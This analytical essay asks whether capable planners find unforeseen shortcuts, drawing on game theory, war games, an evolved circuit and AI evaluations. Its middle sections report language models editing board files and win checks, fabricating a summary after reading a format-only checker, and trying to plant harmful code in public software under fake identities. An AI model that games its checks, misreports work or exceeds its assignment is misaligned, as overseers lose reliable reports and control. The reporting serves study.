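A discovery process is a sequence of games with unawareness in which the discoveries made in one game determine the next. Schipper proves that every finite game with unawareness has a discovery process that ends in a self-confirming game, with players choosing sensibly throughout. Discoveries must eventually end in a finite game because it has a limited number of moves to discover, but there is no such guarantee in an open setting.

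Even in a finite game, players can stop making discoveries before they know every move. Suppose the café assistant had a fourth option that would have pleased both him and the owner. Once the owner stops delegating, the assistant never gets to use it and she never hears of it. Similarly, an inspector who moves to the train may never find the gap in the fence. In another of Schipper's examples, the players still understand the game differently after the discoveries have ended. A long period without surprises is therefore weak evidence that the known list of moves is complete.

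His players also care only about the current round. He assumes this to keep the analysis manageable, but the omission matters because in real conflicts a planner who thinks ahead can save a shortcut for when it is worth most. An opponent who relies on past experience will see no sign of it. For example, a passenger who expects to carry stolen goods one day might buy tickets until then, so that nobody finds the gap before he needs it.

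### Why the mathematics cannot show that unlisted moves exist

Each of these frameworks requires someone to list every move first. Halpern and Rêgo include a game as an omniscient modeller would see it, and Foo and Schipper note that their conditions on the trees imply an objective set of rules. A theorist who models the station with a gap in the fence must know about the gap, even if the inspector doesn't.

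The theorems would hold equally well if the gap in the station led into a locked yard, or if there were no gap. They show what follows if one side has a move that the other has not conceived of, and the station example shows that the effect can be large. Neither shows that such moves exist in real conflicts, or that they are usually any good. Accepting or denying that almost every real setting is a rich domain requires evidence from the real world.

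### Schelling's remark and the use of war games

People who plan for real conflicts have no omniscient modeller to consult. The economist Thomas Schelling considered this the best reason to play war games. In a 1987 essay, quoted by Conversable Economist (2020), he stated what he called an impossibility theorem: no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling thought games also hold people's attention and let officials try out policies that they would not yet want to propose seriously. But careful analysis could in principle produce the same insights, except where an idea has to come from somebody else.

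Schelling's theorem is true almost by definition, since anything a person writes on his list has occurred to him. It applies even to the most brilliant planner, which is a good reason to ask a second person who thinks differently. The inspector will learn more from a teenager who leaves his bicycle behind the shed than from a colleague who has always worked at the east exit.

Players in a war game can introduce moves that nobody has listed, but an umpire or a computer still has to decide what those moves do, and a bad ruling can remove a good idea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) recounts that the Japanese navy lost several aircraft carriers when it gamed the Battle of Midway before fighting it in 1942. The umpires cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend the senior officers who had planned the battle. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle.

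### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known modern dispute of this kind is about Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that Congress ordered and the US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August of that year. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 personnel, some in the field and others at computers. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) describes it in detail, drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials. The scenario was a conflict in the Persian Gulf in 2007. A Blue team of 350 people played the United States, and a Red team of 90 played an unnamed country that most participants took to be Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red.

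Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. When the American fleet was within range, Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from aircraft that flew low and kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the ships. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the fleet's system for tracking and shooting down missiles. By Zenko's count it sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper recalled that it took five or perhaps ten minutes.

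Van Riper also kept his orders away from Blue's eavesdroppers. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages (on motorcycles, according to Slate), and airfield towers signalled to pilots with flashing lights. In his report on the exercise, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), he writes that its intelligence staff believed Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications. Blue could have intercepted those calls.

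The report contains evidence that somebody on Blue's side had listed much of what was coming and the commanders failed to act on it, so the attack was not a clear case of unawareness. It quotes an intelligence summary from mid-July, which described Red's training flights as consistent with preparations for a nearly simultaneous missile strike on a valuable American ship. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue. Blue's database also described Red's way of sending orders. The official final report, as Zenko summarises it, similarly concluded that Red caught Blue off guard largely because Blue kept to well-known, practised tactics.

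The number of ships lost is disputed. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* describes a fleet of 16 ships, all of them sunk. The exercise's controllers officially recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper's report, they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

### The restart

General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had the sunken ships refloated. He had real paratroopers and marines waiting to practise a landing, and only 36 hours to use them. Van Riper had taken part in many war games and, OODA Loop reports, expected such a reset, but he objected to what came next.

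The controllers forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft carrying the landing force, and told it to put its air defences out in the open where Blue could destroy them. They also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. One version of the night-time rules allowed Blue, but not Red, to start combat on land. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise.

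His report gives examples of this scripting. When Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four disputed islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. When Blue failed to find the general played by Van Riper, the controllers scripted the general's location each day until Blue's special forces killed him on schedule.

Kernan defended the restrictions in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing held that September. He said that the event was mainly an experiment in new ways of fighting, and that Red was free to think but not unconstrained. The services could lend ships and troops only for a short time because they needed them for real operations. That is a fair reason to refloat the ships so that the landing force could learn something, but not to treat the landing's success as a test. Before the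 exercise Kernan had promised "free play", with a Red team able to win, and he later told reporters that he wished he hadn't used the phrase.

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, as quoted by Zenko, admits that the controllers eventually constrained Red so much that they had scripted the ending, which ensured a Blue victory. The report's summary still calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts so far. Blue's later success is weak evidence that it had learned to stop attacks like the first one, because Red was no longer free to try something else.

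### A real weakness or a flaw in the simulation

Blue's defeat may also be weaker evidence about real warfare than its fame suggests. A software fault prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the controllers' staff found the fault, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience redid his estimate of the losses without the hits by those missiles. He concluded that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The fault therefore seems to have made little difference, though this was one expert's estimate and nobody ran the battle again. The exercise's designers had also placed the carrier group in the Gulf before play began, so Blue did not choose during the game to bring it so close.

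Other errors helped Blue. Its ships fired 67 more interceptors against ballistic missiles than the navy would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success in shooting down those missiles. Because some errors hurt Blue and others helped it, the simulated losses are a poor measure of how many ships a real attack would have sunk.

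Blue's decisions are stronger evidence of a real weakness than the number of ships sunk. Blue failed to prepare for an attack despite warnings, and fixing the missile software would not change that. According to Just Security, the final report advises commanders that an enemy whose only good option is to strike first may do so. B. B. Bell, the army general who led Blue, called the result a disaster from which everyone had learned, and later set up at least 20 teams to play the enemy.

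The exercise provides little evidence about whether shortcuts favour the more intelligent side. Nobody measured the skill of the two teams, and Van Riper had the advantage of choosing when to attack. It was also a single game that became famous because Red won.

A real war in the same waters later tested part of the result. The United States attacked Iran in February 2026. In June, James Jackson reported in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* that ships with Aegis had intercepted nearly all the cruise missiles, drones and small boats sent against them. By then, the navy had had more than twenty years to prepare for attacks like Van Riper's, so this doesn't prove that the 2002 simulation was wrong. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March and was keeping it closed in June, because most of the mobile missiles, drones and fast boats along its coast had survived. Naval planners had expected for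 decades that Iran would close the strait this way.

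## Documented shortcuts, and problems proved to have none

No theorem in game theory can show that real conflicts contain useful moves nobody has listed, but people have recorded plenty of cases. In some, a program or a person got around the rules, and in others, experts had missed a winning move that the rules allowed. For a few problems, mathematicians have proved that no method better than the known one exists.

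### A circuit that picked up the radio

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how the engineer Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, like the one that keeps time in a quartz watch. The algorithm tries random designs, scores them, and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. A board of switches could rewire the circuit's ten transistors in under a thousandth of a second, so the algorithm could test every design as a real circuit. The oscillator was meant to run at 25,000 cycles a second without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing.

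Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so at first the algorithm would have had nothing to choose between. Layzell therefore gave points for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some other circuits scored highly without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, picked up by the metal tracks on the circuit board. These signals stayed stable for the two-thousandths of a second that scoring took.

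This was an outside-the-rules route, because the designers' understanding of the experiment didn't include radio waves. But it achieved a high score without producing an oscillator. Similarly, a child paid for each jar of blackberries may fill the bottom half of every jar with leaves, which doesn't produce jam any faster. Cases like this are better evidence of careless scoring than of shortcuts to what people wanted.

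The ten working oscillators reached the goal, and they came close to being shortcuts that relied on unknown facts. Layzell could not fully explain how they worked. When he swapped the transistors for supposedly identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. He also simulated the circuits with all the stray electrical effects he expected, but the simulations did not oscillate. An engineer given the complete wiring plan would therefore have had good reason to reject it.

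The circuits avoided capacitors, which are expensive to put on a chip for low frequencies. But some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged, so they would be too unreliable for a product such as a watch.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio. A programmer simulating a laboratory must decide which influences to include, and nobody would have thought to include the other computers. The game theory of unawareness has the same difficulty, because someone must list every move before the analysis starts.

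The algorithm also knew nothing about electronics. The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* suggests that such ignorance can help, because a blind search has no false assumptions about the system. If so, the side that tries the most things may be the one that finds an unforeseen shortcut, and that is not always the more intelligent side.

### When an unforeseen route is cheap

The essay also argues that hidden routes must exist unless someone carefully designs them out. A burglar can treat a building as plaster and wood rather than as the doors, walls and permissions that people usually think of. Bill Mason, a hotel thief, wanted to get into a manager's office, but the door was too closely guarded. He broke into the suite next door and cut through the back of the closet with a drywall knife.

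Mason's route was a true shortcut, since the wall took much less effort than the door. But the same essay quotes the stage magician Teller, who says that a trick fools people when it takes more time, money and practice than they would think worthwhile. He and his partner Penn once produced 500 live cockroaches from a top hat on a talk-show host's desk. The preparation took weeks, and they hired an entomologist to supply slow-moving insects.

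Nobody watching could have foreseen how the trick worked, but it took substantial resources. The gap between how people describe a thing and what it is made of may well guarantee that there are methods they haven't thought of, but those methods won't necessarily take fewer resources than the ones they already have.

### Language models that changed the game

A perfect player at noughts and crosses cannot be beaten without cheating. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) had language models play against a program that played perfectly, on a computer where they could also edit files. Their most common trick was to change the file that stored the board, by giving themselves an extra turn, removing the opponent's marks, or setting up a position one move from victory. Less often, they rewrote the check that determined the winner or replaced the opponent with a weaker one. When told only to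 avoid losing, they frequently left the game.

In a better-known experiment, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a very strong chess engine (*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*). Some models overwrote the record of the board to give the engine a losing position. Models trained to reason at length did this without prompting, while older ones generally needed a hint that normal play would not work.

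Neither experiment surprised its designers, who had set up the games to see whether models would interfere and had left the files unlocked. The results are good evidence that a model may go outside the rules when an easy way to do so is available, but weak evidence that such opportunities are common, because an organiser could remove these ones by locking the files.

Later models still take shortcuts like these, and in more ordinary work. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models eight tasks in which they could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model had to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script that would check its work, found that it checked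 only the format, and made up a summary. All the leading models in the study took such shortcuts at least sometimes in most of the eight tasks.

The study also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%, so a model that had gamed 10 tasks in 100 would then game between 13 and 27. Telling models not to use a particular trick usually lowered the rate, though not always to zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that people outside a laboratory seldom know every trick they would need to forbid.

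The tricks in the study were deliberately easy, so that weak models could use them too. The study therefore measures how often models use an obvious shortcut, and provides little evidence of how good they are at finding a hidden one.

### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a harder test of that ability. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find in earlier ranges, but not in the newest one, Zero Energy. This range imitates a company doing sensitive research, and the attacker's goal is to take over an administrator's account in the research section.

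AISI spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026 AISI reported that two models had. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The newest model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

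The conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to the attack. One of Windows' stronger defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on.

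AISI's engineers had also made a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The models had no passwords, but because they started further in than AISI intended, the result doesn't show that they could have got in from outside.

The mistake is evidence that lists of routes tend to be incomplete. A specialist security company had helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design, but the opening was still there when the test began. Real companies make similar mistakes, often with less expert help.

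For this one network, AISI showed that a shortcut existed, that two models could find it, and that it was cheap to carry out. It didn't test whether an opponent could have blocked it, and an alert defender might or might not have noticed something odd during those 15 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, and that better tools or a human helper could make them more effective.

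In a separate project, AISI asked several models to look for weaknesses that would let an ordinary user of a computing system reach other users' data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150. Each step looked minor, and the danger came from combining them. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Sometimes it isn't clear where the rules end. In another cyber exercise, AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them took actions that involved real people or organisations. One tried to slip harmful code into a public software project using fake online identities. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who read some of AISI's instructions, thought the models had gone well beyond their assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition, according to *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's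 Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The people who wrote the instructions hadn't thought to forbid those actions, so people could disagree about whether they were cheating or overlooked legal moves.

### Slow ships and rings of stones

In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament for the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget and a long, detailed set of rules. Most players brought a modest number of large, balanced ships. Lenat used a program called Eurisko, which tested designs in simulated battles and adjusted its own rules of thumb as it went. It arrived at a swarm of small, slow ships with heavy armour and many weapons, and Lenat won.

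The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to reward manoeuvrable fleets. Eurisko found that a fleet could stay manoeuvrable by destroying its own damaged ships, and Lenat won again. The organisers then went outside the game's rules and said they would end the tournament if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

Eurisko's fleets are an example of overlooked legal moves, because everyone had the rulebook. The second win matters more than the first, since the organisers had a year to close the loophole and a new one appeared. But the opponents were hobbyists who had no computers to run thousands of practice battles. Lenat also reviewed the program's results and threw out bad ideas, and in 1983 he gave himself about 60% of the credit. The case shows what a person and a program could do together with far more practice than anyone else.

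Go has few rules and very strong players, yet it still had an unforeseen shortcut. By 2022 the best programs were far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat one of them, KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it easily.

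In Go, a player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them. The attacking program let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. A decent human player would see that the ring was in danger, but KataGo played elsewhere until it was too late to save it. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this weakness, presumably because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

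People who understood the trick could use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 out of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defences, including extra training against the attack. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, which usually found another way to exploit rings.

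This shortcut favoured the weaker Go player. But the people who found it were intelligent, and they also had a great advantage. They could practise as often as they liked against a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats.

### A counterexample that anyone could check

Mathematicians have also missed shortcuts. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these rules never give the same output for two nearby inputs, so they can be reversed within a small region. The conjecture says that if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another rule of this kind reverses the original for all inputs.

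A spiral car park shows how the conjecture could fail. Seen from directly above, two neighbouring cars on the ramp are always in different places. But a car on the second level can be exactly above a car on the first, so the owner can't tell from that view which level to go to. Disproving the conjecture required only one recipe with constant stretching that sends two different inputs to the same output.

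By July 2026 someone working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, showing that it is false for lists of three or more numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. A reader with the formulas can verify it by working out the determinant, putting in the two inputs and comparing the results.

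This is a particularly clear example of an overlooked legal move. The rules of algebra had not changed, specialists had worked on the problem for decades, and the answer was short enough to check in an afternoon. Short routes can therefore go unnoticed by everyone for a long time, even in a fully defined domain.

### A multiplication that cannot go much faster

The search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) began with another permitted move that had been overlooked, and ended with a proof. Suppose a school cook has one table showing how many portions of each dish each class ordered, and another showing how much of each ingredient goes into one portion of each dish. Multiplying the tables gives the amount of each ingredient that each class needs. With n classes, n dishes and n ingredients, there are n² amounts to calculate, and each is a sum of n products, so the ordinary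 method takes n³ multiplications.

Two classes, two dishes and two ingredients take eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs some extra additions. Larger tables can be cut into quarters, and the same method works on the quarters. A table with 1,024 rows and columns can be halved ten times, so the count falls from 8¹⁰ to 7¹⁰. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the totals as 1,073,741,824 multiplications by the ordinary method and 282,475,249 by Strassen's.

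Mathematicians compare methods for multiplying two n-by-n matrices by their exponent, the power of n at which the work grows. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3, and Strassen's has one of about 2.81. By 2024, other methods had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer has n² entries to write out. A long-standing conjecture holds that methods can get arbitrarily close to 2.

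In October 2026 an OpenAI model reduced the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. In November OpenAI published a second paper proving that the exponent can't go any lower. The proof-checking language Lean has confirmed this for methods that use no division. Doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by 8 with the ordinary method, by 7 with Strassen's, and by about 4.8 at an exponent of 9/4. If the conjecture had been true, the factor could have been close to 4.

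*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the proof works by contradiction. The proof starts from a different task, checking whether any item appears twice in a list. If anyone could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, they could combine the networks that check many separate lists into one network too small to check them all. The paper therefore concludes that no such method exists. Its theorem states that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are not counted.

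For the cook's table of 1,024 rows, that minimum is just under three million, about a hundredth of Strassen's count. The theorem therefore leaves room for better methods at any particular size, though it rules out a better exponent, however intelligent the searcher. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, as Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

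Kasanmascheff reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent greater than 2. Such proofs are rare because they must cover every possible method, including those nobody has imagined. The November paper may contain a second such proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed a step in the paper which, if correct, shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. Researchers had sought such a result since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced it separately, and specialists still have to check the step.

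No shortcut exists here, though many experts had expected one. The exponential time hypothesis failed the same autumn because there was a shortcut where they had trusted there was none. Expert opinion on whether a shortcut exists is therefore unreliable in both directions, even where everyone knows the rules.

The proof was possible because mathematicians can define a method precisely, as a sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that gives every answer exactly. The cook may have an easier way outside that definition. If she only needs a shopping list for the whole school, she can add up the orders for each dish and then multiply the totals by the recipes. For 1,024 dishes and 1,024 ingredients, that takes 1,048,576 multiplications, about a third of the proved minimum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because her list no longer shows what each class needs.

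Nobody can write such a definition for a burglary or a war. A company can sometimes prove that a program follows its specification, but it can't prove that the night porter won't lend somebody his keys. The laws of nature come closest to providing such a definition, but they rule out particular methods, such as using chemistry to turn lead into gold, more often than they rule out goals.

### Why the record cannot give a rate

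The radio, Eurisko and the Go attack are famous because they worked and were surprising. People seldom write up failed searches, so stories like these can't show how often a search succeeds.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 1,000 teams each look for a shortcut in a different system and 20 find one. If all 20 publish but only 1% of the others do, readers will see 20 successes and about 10 failures. The success rate will appear to be about two in three, when it is actually one in fifty.

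Ordinary results also attract less attention. AlphaZero, for example, taught itself chess to a superhuman level and settled largely on openings that people already played. The successes still prove that shortcuts sometimes exist, including in systems that experts have studied closely, but not that they always do. The matrix theorem shows that some precisely stated goals have no shortcut.

A few testers do count failures. The security company Irregular gives models a set of challenges on real software and hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

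| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On challenges harder than the easy ones, the stronger model failed more often than not. This tempers the result from Zero Energy, where the same model never failed in a completed run. The stronger model still solved many more challenges of the same kinds than the older model did, so some of the older model's failures came from a lack of skill rather than the lack of a solution. The elite challenges may have no solution within reach, or the next model may solve some of them.

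Irregular chose the challenges, so these percentages do not give a rate for computer systems in general, let alone for lawsuits or battles. The AISI exercise with internet access covered 122 runs on seven models. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI found 19 actions involving real people or organisations in 10 of the runs (about 8%). That percentage measures how often models went beyond the assignment under deliberately permissive conditions, not how often they found shortcuts that worked.

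To estimate how often capable planners find shortcuts, researchers would have to choose conflicts before the outcomes were known, perhaps at random from a long list of company networks, contract negotiations or military exercises. The defenders would list the routes they foresaw and what each would cost. The planners would then get a fixed amount of time and money to use against defenders who could respond, and researchers would record every failure. Without the defenders' list, nobody could tell whether a successful route had been unforeseen or was much cheaper than the foreseen ones. AISI, for example, published what its models' attacks cost, but there was no foreseen route to compare them with.

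The sample would also need many different settings. Twenty-three successful runs against Zero Energy are evidence about only one. If planners found a shortcut in every one of 59 settings chosen at random, there would be 95% confidence that they would find one in at least 95% of all such settings, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A single failure would weaken that conclusion, but it wouldn't prove that the setting had no shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every time on Zero Energy, which did have one.

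## Whether more options widen the gap between strong and weak planners

Even where shortcuts exist, a much stronger planner may win without them by doing familiar things better. Ted Sanders argues that people should expect this of superhuman AI in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which is good at one task, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, which would be good at nearly all tasks. His main example of ANI is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess from the rules alone.

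### What AlphaZero found in chess

Sanders would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters before they won one, even if they worked together and took a day over each move. But he thinks it played as people do, only more accurately. It fought for the centre, captured pieces and protected its king, and he sees no sign that it found a secret trick. He thinks a superintelligent adviser to a paperclip factory would likewise recommend good equipment, cheap metal and a site near the raw materials.

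AlphaZero's openings support him. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) examined the 12 openings that people had played most often in an online database. AlphaZero came up with all 12 without seeing any human games, and played each of them frequently during training. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), it also arrived at piece values close to those beginners learn.

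The Berlin Defence is a partial exception. It is a reply for Black to an old opening called the Ruy Lopez, and was long thought slightly worse than the usual reply. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero came to prefer the Berlin about nine times in ten, while in the other two it preferred the usual reply almost as strongly. But Vladimir Kramnik had already used the Berlin successfully in his 2000 world championship match. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* recounts that the chess programs of the time rated the resulting endgame as about a pawn better for White. A person therefore saw the move's value long before AlphaZero did, despite those ratings. The Berlin also gives Black only an equal position.

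The absence of a winning trick in chess is weaker evidence than it seems. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so there may be no trick that works against a perfect defender. A trick could still work against people, but AlphaZero trained by playing itself, so it was rewarded for beating itself rather than for fooling humans.

AlphaZero also learned some things that people didn't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted unfamiliar ideas from its network and showed examples to four top grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions of the same kind. Sanders himself says human players learned from AlphaZero to push the pawn near the edge of the board more often and to worry less about giving up pawns to restrict the opponent. Strong players could understand these new ideas, which changed human chess only a little.

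### What changed in Go

Several readers cited Go in reply to Sanders, because programs changed its openings much more. Go players surround territory, which is easiest in the corners. In a 3-3 invasion, a player puts a stone inside the opponent's corner, on the third line from both edges. This wins the corner, but the textbook sequence gives the opponent a strong wall facing the rest of the board, so experts advised against it early in the game. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes how AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, invaded early anyway but left out some of the usual follow-up moves, so the opponent got less of a wall.

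Professionals soon copied the programs. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. After the first strong program was publicly released in February 2017, a pattern that had hardly ever appeared before became the most popular. Its share rose to 18.7%, while the old favourites quickly fell out of use. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been about 8–13% for years, but it rose to as much as 37% as players found better options and settled on a few of them.

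Human play also improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional Go moves. Their quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose. It rose even for moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and for moves so late in the opening that nobody could have memorised the position. Professionals had therefore learned something more general than memorised moves.

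Professional Go players evidently had room to improve, though sixty-six years with little progress might have suggested that their play was close to the best possible. Experts had dismissed many good moves, but none of those moves won the game by itself, and a new opening usually gives only a small advantage.

### Modern Russia and 200 people

Yudkowsky replied in a comment under the post that the more complicated and poorly understood a domain is, the greater the disadvantage of weaker minds, and that Sanders had left out this obvious point. His example at one extreme is noughts and crosses on paper, where a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program. At the other, he imagines present-day Russia invading the 11th-century world with tanks and, if necessary, nuclear weapons, and winning easily. He places chess between these extremes, but much closer to noughts and crosses.

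Another reader added that AlphaZero found no hacks because chess doesn't have any, whereas the real world does. His example was life, which already runs on molecular machinery. Living cells prove that such machinery is possible, but evolution took billions of years to produce them, so they don't show that a planner could design its own version quickly or with few resources.

Another commenter reversed Yudkowsky's argument, saying it was at least as likely that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns sooner in a complicated domain than in a simple one. He also objected that Russia would win because of its economy, infrastructure and resources. He didn't think it obvious that 200 people who arrived in the 11th century with only modern knowledge could conquer anyone.

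Suppose the 200 come from an ordinary town and arrive in a field in 1050. A nurse could persuade midwives to wash their hands, and somebody might remember that people who have had cowpox don't catch smallpox. These are real shortcuts that rely on facts unknown at the time, and they require few resources. But a mechanic who knows how a tank works can't build one without steel, machine tools and fuel. Within a generation the newcomers might make the district healthier and richer than any other, but they could still lose a fight with the local lord's horsemen the week after they arrive.

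The example of the 200 people is a fairer test than the example of Russia because it removes most of the difference in resources. But neither example tests intelligence, since nobody in them is cleverer than anybody else. Like the air conditioner example, they show how useful centuries of discoveries are, but they don't show that one planner could make those discoveries quickly alone. The opposing claim about diminishing returns came without evidence.

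### Bigger boards and more luck

Games provide some evidence about the capability gap, which is the part of the difference in results that comes from skill and not from the starting position. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, compare games by counting levels of skill. They look for the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. Their estimates are lower limits:

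| Game | Levels of skill |
|---|---|
| Go on the full 19 × 19 board | 40 |
| Chess | 16 |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board | 14 |
| Draughts | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 |
| Poker | 1 |

The figures for Go fit Yudkowsky's view, because the game has far more levels of skill on a bigger board with the same rules. The comparison is rough, though, since the full-board estimate comes from human players and the small-board estimate comes from programs.

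A cleaner test used Chinese dark chess, in which the pieces start face down. Cauwet and colleagues compared six versions of one program that differed only in how many practice games each simulated before a move. When the researchers doubled the size of the board, the gap between the strongest and weakest versions grew from 271 to 324 Elo points, which raises the stronger version's expected score against the weaker from about 83% to about 87%.

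But each version's rating came from games against a program of a different design. The strongest version scored 82% against that program on the ordinary board and only 71% on the double one, so the same change widened one gap and narrowed another. Extra space helps the planner whose method handles it better, which is not always the planner who was ahead.

Poker is at the bottom of the table even though its players make many decisions. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, found that poker ratings are about as tightly bunched as chess ratings would be if coin flips decided three-quarters of the games. Luck hides differences in skill in any single game, but a better player usually comes out ahead after about a hundred games. Lambrecht also compared two kinds of online poker. Skill varied more in Omaha, where each player holds four private cards,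 than in Texas Hold'em, where each holds two. It varied less in faster games, presumably because players had less time to use their options.

Strong players sometimes act as if extra options help the better side. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He lost the first. In the second, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The sequence settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to create complications, and Shin won by 4.5 points.

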